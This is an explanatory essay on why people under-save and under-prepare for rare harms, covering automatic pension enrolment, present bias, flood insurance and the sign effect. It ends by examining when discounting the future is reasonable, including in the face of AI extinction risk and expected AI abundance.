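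Withdrawals reduce retirement savings the most. Workers who left their employer took 42% of the money out as cash instead of moving it to another retirement account. People with pots of similar size cashed out at similar rates whether or not their employer had enrolled them automatically. But automatic enrolment creates many small pots, and workers are more likely to cash those out. The employer could also close a pot of less than $1,000 and post the worker a cheque without asking.

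An extra 0.6% of income is still worth having. For someone who earns 40,000 a year, it is 240 a year, which grows to about 29,000 over 40 years at 5% interest. If she already saves 6% of her wage, or 2,400 a year, those savings would grow to about 290,000, so the extra 0.6% would add a tenth. An extra 2.2% would have added over a third.

Escalation added only 0.2% of income at the two firms that introduced it on top of automatic enrolment. In a larger group of 21 firms, 43% of employees accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. These figures are less certain than those for enrolment. The investment company Vanguard reports acceptance of 60% or more in the plans it runs. When Choi and colleagues raised acceptance in their own data to match, the gain from escalation alone rose to 0.9%, but they deliberately made the generous assumption that none of the added increases would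 have happened anyway.

Some of the new saving also comes from borrowing, which the 0.6% figure doesn't include. Beshears and colleagues could measure the effect of automatic enrolment on debt because the authorities randomly assigned the dates when small British employers had to start it. Each month of automatic enrolment added £32 to £38 to the average worker's pension and £7 to their unsecured debt, so debt offset about a fifth of the saving. But workers also defaulted on fewer loans, so the borrowing does not seem to have got them into financial trouble.

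Nine firms are a small sample, and all used the same company to keep their pension records. The long-run estimates also assume that workers who leave find a similar plan at their next job and behave as they did before. The 0.6% figure could easily be wrong for the country as a whole, but there is much stronger evidence that the early figures were too high. In a database of more than two million American savers, 40% of those leaving a job cashed out their whole account. A review by the finance researcher Jonathan Reuter also concludes that the long-run effects are smaller than the short-run ones.

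### How present bias could fill the account and then empty it

In *Present Bias Causes and Then Dissipates Auto-Enrollment Savings Effects*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2022) built a model in which present bias can make the same worker never get round to leaving a pension plan and then spend the money quickly once she can withdraw it.

The worker in the model is naive and holds ten jobs of five years each. After that she receives a pension of two thirds of her wage, in addition to her savings. She can't withdraw savings from an employer's plan while she works there. When she changes jobs, the money moves to an individual retirement account, and she can withdraw it at any time if she pays a 10% penalty. Changing her contribution rate takes a tiny amount of effort.

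If the worker has no present bias, she corrects any default she doesn't like straight away, so automatic enrolment makes no difference to her. She retires with savings worth 14 years' wages. If she is present-biased and has to enrol herself, she always plans to do it in a moment, never does, and retires with no savings. If her employer enrols her at 3% of her wage, she also plans to change that in a moment but never does, so she keeps saving.

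Then she changes jobs. She has been living on 97% of her wage, but she believes that she is about to start saving properly and will live on about 81% from now on. In the model, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to how much she is spending. A dollar she withdraws leaves 90 cents after the penalty, which is worth 0.90/0.97, or 0.93, to her now. If she leaves it in the account, she expects to spend it at a time when she is living on less, so it is worth β/0.81, or about 1.23β. (The interest it would earn cancels out against her long-run discount rate.) She therefore withdraws money if

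β < 0.93 / 1.23, or about 0.75

If her β is below about 0.58, she spends everything she saved in her first nine jobs and retires with only the savings from the tenth. At 0.65, she empties the account after each of the first five jobs. She then starts to keep some of the money, because retirement is closer and she has saved less than she expected.

These thresholds are low compared with most experimental estimates of β. A typical person with a β of 0.9 would not withdraw the money in this model, so present bias could explain the observed withdrawals only if some workers are much more impatient than average. The model also leaves out unexpected expenses. Someone who has just lost her job may need her pension money for rent, and might withdraw it even if she has no present bias. Beshears and colleagues acknowledge that access to savings can be useful in such cases.

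### Explanations that need no present bias

Taha Choukhmane, an economist at MIT, thinks a small amount of hassle is enough to explain why people stay at the default. In *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025), he used records from more than 100 American pension plans and a survey that follows British workers over time. He too found that automatic enrolment had large effects after a year and modest ones after three, although it did make saving less unequal. A model without present bias matched these patterns if the time, attention and trouble of changing one's contribution rate were equivalent to losing about $250.

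Earlier researchers had needed a cost of $1,000 to $3,000 to explain why workers put off enrolling, because they assumed that a worker who didn't enrol this year permanently lost a year's tax relief and employer contributions. Choukhmane pointed out in the 2019 version of his paper that she can make up for much of this by paying in more later. In his American data, the typical worker who had to enrol herself caught up within three years with the typical worker enrolled by her employer. If waiting costs her little, a small obstacle is enough to make her put off enrolling.

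Automatic enrolment at one job can also reduce saving at the next. Choukhmane followed British workers who moved to employers that did not yet enrol people automatically. Those whose previous employer had enrolled them were about 13 percentage points less likely to join the new plan than colleagues from employers without automatic enrolment. They also contributed less, by 0.35% of salary. He found no such reduction when the new employer also enrolled people automatically. So automatic enrolment doesn't seem to create a habit of saving.

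A fixed cost of $250 explains the pattern of contributions well, but it doesn't easily explain why some employees said they would save more soon and then didn't. Someone who correctly judged that the form wasn't worth the effort would not have planned to fill it in. Present bias explains those broken plans, and so does over-optimism about how much free time one will have next month. Both could contribute alongside ordinary hassle, and the $250 may partly reflect effort that seems larger because it has to be made today.

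Whether automatic enrolment makes people better off depends partly on which of these explanations is right. In Choukhmane's model, workers are better off by their own standards when they have to enrol themselves, because tax relief and employer contributions already encourage them to save more than they need. Automatic enrolment is better if the government is more patient than its citizens or gives extra weight to people on low incomes, who gain most from it in the long run.

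Starting to save late is not, by itself, good evidence of hyperbolic discounting. In *Time Inconsistency and Retirement Choice*, Findley and Caliendo (2015) compared a naive hyperbolic discounter with an exponential one in a model where people choose when to retire. Both start work at 25 and retire at 66, but the hyperbolic discounter originally plans to retire at 61. Because she expects a longer retirement, she borrows about half as much when young as the exponential discounter and starts saving 2.7 years earlier. She then saves less than she planned and keeps postponing retirement to make up for it. By 66, she has 97% as much saved as the exponential discounter.

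When Findley and Caliendo fixed the retirement age at 66 for both savers, they got the usual result, with the hyperbolic discounter borrowing more and saving later. Their finding therefore depends on people being able to work longer than they planned, which illness or unemployment can prevent. The model also leaves out enrolment, so it can't explain why people put it off. It does weaken the argument that governments should help people reach the savings goals they once set, because the hyperbolic discounter's goal was based on a retirement date she was never going to keep.

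### Locks and compulsion

If workers lose most of the gain from automatic enrolment when they change jobs, governments could restrict early withdrawals. In the leakage model, locking the accounts until retirement doesn't discourage anyone from saving, because naive workers never expect to withdraw the money early. Beshears and colleagues note that Americans can withdraw their pension savings early more easily than people in several other rich countries.

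More of the increase in saving seems to last when saving is compulsory than when enrolment is automatic. Choi and colleagues cite a 2014 estimate by Raj Chetty and others that people offset about 30% of any increase in compulsory pension saving by saving less elsewhere or borrowing more, which leaves 70%. At the four American firms, only about a quarter of the first-year gain from automatic enrolment survived. The gap is wide, though the comparison is rough because the two figures measure different kinds of loss.

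A default can also have a stronger effect if opting out is expensive, as in Britain. The government raised the minimum contribution for automatically enrolled workers from 2% of income to 5% and then 8%, and the share opting out did not rise significantly. Over the same period, the employer contribution that a worker would lose by opting out rose from 1% to 3%. American workers who refuse an automatic increase often give up much less.

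Choi and colleagues also suggest milder changes. A worker's contribution rate could follow her to her next job, so that she doesn't start again at 3%, or the default rate could rise with her age instead of her years at one firm. Either change would reduce the harm that changing jobs does to retirement saving, but wouldn't stop withdrawals.

A complete lock can hurt a worker who loses her job or falls ill and needs the money long before she retires, which the leakage model leaves out. How strict the rules should be also depends partly on how much people differ in present bias. In another model by Beshears and co-authors, if some people are much more present-biased than others, the best system keeps a large part of everyone's wealth out of reach until retirement. This protects the most impatient people but leaves those who would have managed well on their own somewhat worse off. To reduce that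 harm, Beshears and colleagues suggest that employers could also pay part of each wage into a separate emergency account, which workers could use at any time.

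## Why rare and remote harms get little preparation

A worker who never fills in her pension form will almost certainly live long enough to need the money, but a homeowner who never protects her house from floods may never experience one. If the chance of a flood is 1% each year, independently of other years, she has a 74% chance of living there for 30 years without one. Her failure to prepare may therefore have more to do with how she judges that 1% than with how much weight she gives the future.

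### How a flood barrier can look like a waste of money

Suppose a barrier costs 5,000, lasts 30 years and would prevent 40,000 of damage in a flood. At a 1% chance per year, it prevents 400 of damage a year on average. If these sums stand for utility, the barrier is worth

V = p × L × (the sum of her weights on years 1 to 30)

where p is the yearly chance of a flood as she sees it and L is the damage. If her weights fall by 3% a year, they add up to 19.4 and the barrier is worth about 7,750 to her. Each row below changes one thing.

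| What changes | Value of the barrier today | Worth 5,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7,750 | Yes |
| She has a present bias, β, of 0.7 | 5,420 | Yes |
| Her weights fall by 7% a year | 4,710 | No |
| She thinks the chance is 0.5% | 3,870 | No |
| She counts only the first three years | 1,130 | No |
| She treats the chance as zero | 0 | No |

With a β of 0.7, she still thinks the barrier is worth building, but like the town with its flood wall, she may keep putting it off. In the last four rows she doesn't want it, and only one of those rows uses a higher discount rate.

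The three-year row is based on an example from Howard Kunreuther, an economist who studied disaster insurance. In Penn Today's *Why don't we better prepare for disasters?*, he describes people who, when told to raise a flood-prone house, look for a return within two or three years, although the work should last for decades. Kunreuther and Meyer (2020), in *Role of Heuristics and Biases in Decision-making for Low Probability Events*, call this myopia and list five other biases that leave people unprepared: forgetting past disasters, optimism, keeping to the status quo, considering only some of the facts, and copying others.

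### People usually discount losses less than gains

Most experiments find that people discount future losses less steeply than future gains, a result known as the sign effect. This suggests that people don't neglect future harms just because they are in the future. Hardisty and Weber (2009), in *Discounting Future Green*, asked 65 American adults to imagine winning $250 in a lottery or having to pay a $250 parking fine. On average, they considered winning $250 at once as good as winning $337.50 in a year, but paying $250 at once as bad as paying only $265 in a year, which implies yearly discount rates of 35% for the gain and 6% for the loss. No one was willing to wait a year for the prize without a larger sum, but 28% either preferred to pay the fine at once or didn't mind when they paid.

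The same pattern appeared for air quality and health in a second study, of people from areas with polluted air. On average, participants valued 12 weeks of good health now as much as 21.2 weeks a year from now, but they considered 12 weeks of illness now as bad as 11.9 weeks a year from now, which means they did not discount the illness.

The pattern is also common outside the United States. In *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022) tested 13,629 people in 61 countries for five departures from constant discounting. The most common departure in 49 of the countries was discounting gains more than losses, which 40.1% of all participants did.

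One explanation is that many people dread unpleasant things and would rather get them over with. Dread may not lead people to prepare for floods, though, because nobody can get a flood over with early, and a homeowner who doesn't expect one has nothing to dread. The wording of a choice also matters. In the experiments reported in *Dread and the Disvalue of Future Pain*, people chose to bring pain forward more often when the researchers presented the outcomes as an increase in pain than when they presented the same outcomes as a decrease. A homeowner might likewise discount the benefit of a flood barrier more steeply when thinking of it as gaining some safety than when thinking of it as avoiding a loss.

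People still discount losses. In Hardisty and Weber's third study, participants judged 28 days of worse air starting now to be as bad as 34 days starting in a year or 58 days starting in ten years, so a harm a decade away counted for about half as much as an immediate one. The choices were hypothetical, and the harms were certain to happen and at most ten years away. Within those limits, delay alone does not seem enough to explain why people would ignore a serious harm.

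### Learning about rare events from experience

People can learn about a danger from a description, such as a flood map, or from experience. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, compared these two ways of learning among 100 students in Israel. Half read the odds on a screen. The others could click two buttons as often as they liked to see what each paid, before choosing one to play for real money.

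In one problem, the students could accept a sure loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which loses slightly more on average. Accepting the sure loss is like buying insurance. Of the students who read the odds, 64% chose the sure loss, compared with 28% of those who learned by clicking. Across the six problems, students acted as if they gave rare events too much weight when they read about them and too little when they learned from experience.

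Part of the reason is that students took small samples. The median student clicked 15 times per problem, or about seven times per button, and seven clicks miss a 10% event 48% of the time. All 12 students who saw the large loss less often than its odds implied chose the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who saw it at least that often. Students also relied more on what they had seen recently. The second half of their clicks predicted 75% of their choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

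The stakes were tiny, since losing 32 points cost 64 cents. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar also objected that the students may have judged their samples correctly but been unlucky in what they saw. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) argues that people underweight rare events by more than unlucky sampling can explain. So telling the homeowner the odds should help if her only problem is that she hasn't seen a flood, but a flood map won't be enough if she relies on recent years even when she knows the odds.

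Elke Weber, who worked on both the clicking experiment and the discounting studies, applied this idea to global warming in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006). She argues that people take precautions when they feel worried, and that personal experience worries them more than statistics do. Few people at the time had noticed serious harm from a warming climate, so she expected little alarm. She thinks hyperbolic discounting mostly restates people's neglect of the future without explaining it. Her account also predicts that people will overreact just after a rare event, because they give it too much weight then.

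Even when people worry, they may not prepare well. In an experiment Weber describes, Argentine farmers who received a forecast of bad growing conditions became more worried about the climate but less worried about politics, although the political risk had not changed. She also found that American farmers who were concerned about global warming in the early 1990s tended to take one precaution and then stop, even when several were advisable.

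Dutt and Gonzalez tested choices about climate risks more directly than the button-clicking experiments, whose results may not extend to global warming. People who read a description of the risks took more of them when the harm would come late than when it would come early. Timing made no difference among people who learned from experience, so delay does not seem to have been their main reason for taking risks.

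### Flood insurance before and after a flood

American flood insurance offers a test with real money. The government sets the price and doesn't raise it after a flood, and homeowners can look up their risk on public maps. Gallagher (2014), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, compared how many people had policies before and after large floods. In communities that flooded, the number of policies per person was 9% higher a year after the flood than in the year before it. It then fell steadily, and after nine years the effect was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. (A 9% rise means that a town with 100 policies would have 109.)

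A flood is a reason to raise one's estimate of flood risk, but that estimate should not fall back so quickly. Suppose a homeowner thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be 1% or 2%, so her average estimate is 1.5%. After a flood, she should raise it to 1.67%. Nine years without another flood should lower it only to about 1.65%. Most communities also have decades of flood records, so one more flood should change people's estimates very little. In a 2013 version of his paper, Gallagher simulated homeowners who made full use of 50 years of flood history, and their estimates did not follow the rise and fall in insurance.

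People may forget the flood, or newcomers who never saw it may replace those who did. Gallagher could not follow individual households, so he could not fully separate these explanations. The number of policies fell faster in growing communities, which suggests that newcomers play a part. But if newcomers were the main explanation, the rise in policies after a flood should have been larger in counties where many people move in, and it was not.

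News coverage also increased insurance take-up. In communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one, take-up rose by about a third as much as in the flooded community. The increase was the same whether or not the two places had similar flood histories, so viewers do not seem to have considered how relevant the flood was to their own risk.

Most homeowners pay premiums 30% to 40% higher than the damage the government expects, so someone who could afford to repair her own house might reasonably cancel her policy.

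The effect of a flood can also last longer. *Learning from experience* (Petkov and Ortega, 2025) found that the increase in insurance following one large flood disappeared after three years inside the official flood zone but persisted just outside it. People outside the zone may have learned for the first time that their homes could flood, while officials had already warned those inside.

Simulated disasters can also lead people to prepare. In *Do Disaster Experience and Knowledge Affect Insurance Take-up Decisions?* (Cai and Song, 2015), farmers played an insurance game, which increased their purchases of real weather insurance by 46%. The game didn't change how likely they thought a disaster was. Telling farmers the probability of a disaster also increased purchases, and this had the larger effect when farmers got both. Describing a risk can therefore get people to prepare, at least when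 they can buy insurance against it.

### Treating small chances as zero

Some people ignore a danger if it seems unlikely enough. Kunreuther and Meyer call the cut-off a threshold level of concern. Below it, people don't think about how bad the damage would be, so a larger possible loss may not make them more willing to protect themselves.

Homeowners may ignore a 1% chance of disaster next year because it falls below their threshold for concern, so Kunreuther and Meyer suggest telling them the chance of at least one disaster in 25 years. They put this at more than one in four. At a constant 1% a year, it is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%, which is still much harder to dismiss than 1%.

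A threshold could also explain why people cancel their insurance. In BRINK's *Which biases are impacting your decision making*, Kunreuther says that people often buy a policy after a disaster and cancel it after a few years without a loss. The disaster may raise their estimate of the risk above the threshold, and the years without a loss may bring it back below.

Hertwig and colleagues found that people give rare events too much weight when they read about them, which seems to conflict with the tendency to ignore small chances. Weber suggests, as a hypothesis for others to test, that people may overweight a small chance of something they dread and ignore the same chance of something that doesn't frighten them.

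### Thinking it will happen to someone else

A homeowner can accept that 22% of houses like hers will flood within 25 years and still think that hers will stay dry. In an interview with Wharton Magazine, Robert Meyer, Kunreuther's co-author, called excessive optimism the most fundamental of the six biases they describe, though he said the importance of each varies from case to case. This is an expert's judgement, and confirming it would require a direct comparison of the biases.

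Optimism limits what better information can do, because people may believe the general figure for a risk but not apply it to themselves. Kunreuther and Meyer therefore suggest some measures that don't depend on homeowners worrying more or judging the risk correctly. A bank could offer a loan for flood protection as part of the mortgage, with yearly repayments smaller than the yearly saving on insurance. Insurers could also include flood cover in ordinary home insurance unless the owner opts out, much as employers do with pensions.

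### Whether climate change feels far away

Psychological distance is how far away an event feels in time, place, social relation or likelihood. The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman argue that people picture distant events in abstract terms and near ones in concrete detail. Weber adds that abstract pictures arouse less emotion. Coastal flooding in 50 years may therefore worry people less than a hurricane due tomorrow, even if they expect the flooding to do more damage.

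Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) reviewed the research in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* and found little evidence that people see climate change as distant, or that seeing it that way explains why they do little about it. In opinion polls, most people say that climate change is happening now and close to them. Those who see it as more distant don't necessarily do less about it, and making it feel closer doesn't reliably lead to more action.

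It can be hard to make climate change feel closer. Seger, Burkardt and colleagues (2026), in *Whose house is on fire; when will we fail?*, tried to bring it closer in time and to people's own social world, but with inconsistent effects on how distant it felt. The theory also doesn't clearly predict that closeness leads to more action. According to *“Proximising” climate change reconsidered*, it implies that closeness changes how people make decisions, not how willing they are to act. In two experiments, participants who focused on climate change as near relied more on fear in their judgements, while those who focused on it as distant relied more on scepticism.

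This is good evidence against campaigns that assume distance is the main obstacle, but it is less informative about dangers that have not yet done visible damage. People may see climate change as close because they have lived through or read about heatwaves and floods that they connect with it. A danger without such events might still feel remote.

### Less distress about future suffering

Many of the people a remote harm would hurt are strangers, and some are not yet born. Coleman and DeSteno (2024), in *Intertemporal Empathy Decline*, asked 399 people to imagine a woman breaking her ankle while jogging, either in 2022 or 25 years later. People who read about the later accident felt about half a point less distressed on a nine-point scale, though they did not predict significantly less pain for the woman. A second experiment, with 672 people and a breathing problem instead of a broken ankle,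 gave similar results.

Coleman and DeSteno conclude that people care less about future suffering even though they expect it to be just as painful as present suffering. The evidence that people care less is stronger than the evidence that they expect equal pain. In both experiments, people predicted slightly less pain for future sufferers, and this difference was between half and two thirds as large as the difference in their own distress. The difference in predicted pain may be real but too small for these experiments to detect reliably.

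Participants who had imagined Mary suffering in the future agreed more strongly that future lives matter as much as present ones. But overall, participants still leaned towards treating three people now instead of 300 people in 50 years. Some may have expected medicine to improve or doubted that the help would ever arrive, so this preference doesn't prove indifference to future people.

In a third experiment, people gave less to a charity that helps in the future than to a similar one that helps now, and lower empathy partly explained the difference. In a fourth, imagining the future sufferer more vividly narrowed the gap in empathy. That gap was only half a point on a nine-point scale, so it probably adds to neglect of future people without being the main cause.

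### Harms that have never happened

People judge risks by experience, which is the clearest reason to expect them to neglect a harm that has never happened. They have seen no cases of it, and each year without one seems to confirm that they are safe. But a disaster with a 1% chance each year has a 61% chance of not happening in 50 years, so even 50 years without one is weak evidence that it won't happen. A threshold of concern also predicts neglect if people think the yearly chance is small, and no past disaster has made them reconsider. Optimism could have the same effect, although it is harder to believe that only other people will suffer if the harm would affect everyone.

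Other findings suggest that an unprecedented danger could cause a lot of alarm. People can know about it only from descriptions, which often lead them to give rare events too much weight. Weber also reviews research in which people felt more threatened by hazards that were new, poorly understood, potentially catastrophic or beyond their control. People are therefore more likely to neglect a new danger that seems gradual and manageable than one that seems sudden and uncontrollable.

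The sign effect gives no reason to expect people to ignore a harm they believe is coming, and the climate research gives little reason to blame psychological distance. Weaker empathy matters mainly when the victims would be other people far in the future. Forgetting cannot explain why people fail to prepare for a first disaster, but it may limit how long a warning works. A flood raised insurance purchases for less than a decade, and the effect of a warning alone might fade sooner.

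## When giving less weight to the future is reasonable

It can be reasonable to ignore a distant harm or put off paying to prevent it. A person may not live to see the benefit, may learn something useful by waiting, or may be helping people so much richer than she is that they hardly need it. These can all be good reasons to do less now, but each has limits.

### The chance of not being there

A hazard rate is the chance per year that an event ends the situation a person is planning for, such as her own death or the failure of her pension fund. If the hazard is h every year, the chance that the event has not happened after t years is (1 − h)ᵗ. A saver with no other reason for impatience should give year t that weight, so under a constant hazard she should discount exponentially.

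Nate Soares applies this reasoning to humanity as a whole. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI behave as intended. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left.

Even odds over ten years correspond to a constant hazard of about 6.7% a year, which gives year 30 a weight of 0.125. One unit saved at 5% grows to 4.32 units by then, but their weighted value is only 0.54 units today. If Soares would otherwise consume the same amount at both dates, he does better to spend the money now.

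The 0.125 assumes that the hazard stays constant, but his odds cover only ten years. Other beliefs fit the same odds and lead to different conclusions about saving:

| How the even odds over ten years arise | Weight on year 30 | Value today of one unit saved at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard of 6.7% a year | 0.125 | 0.54 |
| Constant but unknown hazard, averaging 10% a year | 0.25 | 1.08 |
| All the danger falls within the ten years | 0.50 | 2.16 |

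The middle row uses the biologist Peter Sozou's 1998 result. As *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* explains, a person who doesn't know the hazard should average the weights given by each possible hazard, so the low hazards matter most at long delays. For one particular spread of beliefs about the hazard, the average is exactly the hyperbola 1/(1 + kt), with k = 0.1 in this row. The last row describes someone who expects people either to lose control of superintelligent AI soon or to make it safe for good. Saving is worthwhile in both rows.

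Her plans stay consistent all the same. Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, proves that this holds however the hazard rises or falls, as long as she updates her beliefs correctly and discounts for time itself at a constant rate. (For death the hazard rises with age, but someone unsure how frail she is may still become more confident of surviving as the years pass.)

Survival risk is a poor reason to procrastinate. Dasgupta and Maskin show this in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* with an example from O'Donoghue and Rabin. In February, most people would rather spend seven hours on a tax return on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April, but as 1 April approaches they want to put it off. Suppose the chore might disappear, perhaps because Congress repeals the tax. If it is still there in late March, it will probably not disappear, so they argue that the taxpayer should be more determined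 than before to do it on 1 April. In Halevy's model her ranking stays the same, so neither account gives her a reason to postpone.

Dasgupta and Maskin offer another explanation, based on the chance that rewards arrive early. A blackbird waiting for blackberries might find them ripe ahead of time. As the days pass and the berries stay unripe, an early meal becomes less likely, and it can make sense to switch to smaller berries that are due sooner. Evolution may have left people with a similar urge, which misleads them when rewards come on fixed dates.

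### Providing for the years one may survive

Annapurna (2026) put the question *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* to readers of LessWrong, a forum where many people expect superintelligent AI soon. One replied that even someone with an 80% chance of dying within two years needs a plan for the other 20%, in which case she would have her whole life ahead of her. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) also recommends saving in case the future turns out to be normal.

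Their reply is strong because an extra dollar is worth most to a person who has very little. If doubling consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to an eighth, as Scholz and colleagues assumed, a saver with a 5% return, no impatience and no hazard should plan to consume 63% more in year 30 than today. With a constant hazard of 6.7% a year, she should plan to consume 19% less than today. That is a large reduction, but she still needs an income in year 30. Whether she should stop paying into her pension depends on what she has already saved. Soares, for example, still has the account he opened when he worked at Google.

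Fear of catastrophe seems to reduce saving. At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or more. In *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, Russett and Slemrod (1992) analysed telephone surveys from 1990 and found that people who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving. The link remained after they allowed for many economic, demographic and psychological differences, although a survey like this cannot show that the fear was the cause. The war did not happen, and anyone who had stopped saving because of it reached the 1990s with less money. That doesn't prove the fear was unreasonable, but it shows why people who fear a catastrophe might still save in case it doesn't happen.

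### Abundance and displacement

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, also thinks people needn't save for retirement, but his reason is that he expects AI to make everyone rich. In *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that Musk advised people not to worry about "squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years". He expects people to have whatever they want, with or without savings, so extra money would add little to their lives in old age. A person who accepts this argument can still care as much about her life at 70 as about her life today.

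Suppose savings will be worthless if the abundance Musk predicts arrives, but will matter as usual if it doesn't. At a 5% annual return, money grows 4.32-fold over 30 years, so a saver who would otherwise consume the same amount now and in 30 years should save if the chance that her savings will matter is above 1/4.32, or 23%. She should stop saving only if she is more than three quarters sure of Musk's prediction. Pavithran (2026) points out in *Elon Musk's bold AI prediction* that cheap production doesn't guarantee everyone access to what machines make. Access depends largely on who owns the machines and how the gains are shared.

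If the gains from AI go mainly to its owners, people who live on wages have a reason to save more. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) models a sudden advance in AI that raises total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share. The household then consumes 25% less, and in the model an extra dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much to it as before. Shares in AI companies would gain from the same event, so they are a partial hedge. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write everything except the preface. He says one proposition is wrong as written, but it concerns whether households would block AI development, and the hedging argument doesn't depend on it.

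*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models an even stronger motive to save by assuming that a household's wealth will determine how much AI labour it controls. It is sensible for each household to save more to get a larger share of that labour, but because they all do so, nobody's share grows.

### A danger that a society can reduce

A saver has to take the risk of human extinction as given because her pension contributions won't change it, but a society deciding whether to reduce that risk can't, since its decision can change the risk.

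Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that the greater the threat of extinction, the weaker the incentive to prevent it. In their model, people face a yearly chance m of dying and a yearly chance M that humanity dies out. Someone who cares only about herself gives next year a weight of (1 − m)(1 − M). For someone who cares about her descendants as much as herself, and whose family stays the same size, the weight is 1 − M, because her family continues after individual deaths but not after extinction. People who come to believe in a higher M should therefore become more impatient and, Growiec and Prettner conclude, less willing to invest in prevention.

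The chance that civilisation will end is a reason to give less weight to the future, except when judging a measure that people believe will lower that chance. This exception covers almost every case that matters, since nobody would propose such a measure for any other reason. Suppose each further year of civilisation is worth one unit, and the chance of it ending each year is a constant h. The expected total is then 1/h, so at 6.7% people can expect about 15 more years. Halving the risk gives them about 30. Expecting to last only 15 years is therefore a poor reason for a society to refuse to pay for the measure, since the measure would raise that number.

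The hazard does lower the value of other long-term projects. The town's flood wall costs 1 unit and returns 3 in 30 years, but at a hazard of 6.7% a year that return is worth only 0.375 units today. The hazard also lowers the value of a small reduction in one danger when large dangers remain. Cutting this year's chance of extinction by one percentage point saves 1% of the years that would follow. That is about two years if the hazard afterwards is 0.5% a year, but less than two months if it is 6.7%. So a society can reasonably discount a measure's benefits for the risk it cannot reduce, but not for the risk the measure would remove.

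Soares takes the risk of extinction as given when he decides not to save. This is consistent with his statements that extinction is not inevitable and that he does everything he can to stop it.

The case for reducing AI risk doesn't require much concern for distant generations. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that American policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger is spread over two decades, this could justify spending 5% of GDP a year. In most scenarios in his full model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even if future generations count for nothing. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

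These figures depend on whether the spending works. Someone who accepts that the risk is real but thinks no available measure would reduce it has a better argument against paying than someone who appeals to a high discount rate.

### Waiting to learn more

Waiting is valuable when it brings information that could change a decision and when acting now would be hard to undo. Economists call this option value. Suppose a sea wall costs 100 and there is a 50% chance that the town will need it, in which case it prevents 240 of damage. Building now prevents 120 of damage on average, for a net gain of 20. If surveyors will find out next year whether the town needs the wall, the town can wait and build only if it does. Waiting then gives a 50% chance of a net gain of 140, which is worth 70 on average, or 50 more than building now.

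The 50 is the cost of the wall multiplied by the chance that the town won't need it. Waiting can't save more than this, however bad the flood would be. But if the sea is dangerous, the flood may come during the year of waiting, when it is too late to build. Call the chance of this q and the damage L. Ignoring discounting, waiting is better only if

q < 100 / (L − 100)

If the damage is 240, the town should wait unless q is above 71%. That threshold falls to about 5% for damage of 2,000 and about 1% for damage of 10,000. The larger the irreparable loss, the less likely it has to be for waiting to be a mistake.

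Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a related point in 1974 about building on wild land. A developer can wait until next year to build, but cannot easily restore the land after building. If people may later learn that wild land is more valuable than they thought, they have a reason to build less now. The value of information is therefore a reason to prefer whichever choice is easier to reverse, which may mean stopping something already under way.

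Both sides of the argument about AI can appeal to the value of learning more before acting. Those who oppose early regulation want to learn more before imposing costs, while those who want to slow development want to learn more before anyone builds a system that people can't control. A government can repeal a law, but it can't restore the benefits people missed while the law delayed medical advances. It might have no way to undo a loss of control. If an irreversible loss of control is a real possibility, that is a strong reason for caution, but it doesn't show which precaution would work.

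Waiting also has to produce the information in time to act on it. Growiec and Prettner point out that people who dismiss the risk of extinction because it has never happened will have no chance to correct their beliefs if it does. Research and smaller accidents can provide earlier evidence, so a good argument for waiting includes what people expect to learn, by when, and what they would then do. A worker can meet this standard if she delays her pension form until she knows whether she will keep her job, but not if she expects to learn nothing new by next month.

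### When the future is richer

Governments that compare costs today with benefits decades away often use a formula from Ramsey's 1928 article:

r = ρ + ηg

Here r is the yearly discount rate for consumption, ρ (rho) is the rate at which the weight given to utility falls over time, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η (eta) measures how quickly an extra unit of consumption loses value as people get richer. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra unit to her if η is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if η is 2.

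Suppose consumption grows by 2% a year and η is 2. An extra unit of consumption next year is worth 1/1.02², or 0.961, as much as one today, because people will be slightly richer. If ρ is 1.5%, its value falls to 0.947, so a project has to return about 5.6% to be worthwhile. The formula gives 5.5%, a close approximation when rates are small.

The best-known dispute about these numbers followed the British government's 2006 review of the economics of climate change. Nicholas Stern, who led the review, recommended strong, early cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus, an American economist who had built one of the first models of the climate and the economy, favoured a slower start.

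| | ρ | η | g | r | Value today of 1 million in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 249,000 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | about 2% | 5.5% | 4,700 |

Stern thought it wrong to give people's welfare less weight because they live later. His 0.1% is an annual hazard rate for human extinction, equivalent to a 9.5% chance within a century. Nordhaus thought the discount rate should match the returns that people require on their investments. Otherwise a government might spend money on the climate that would have done future people more good elsewhere.

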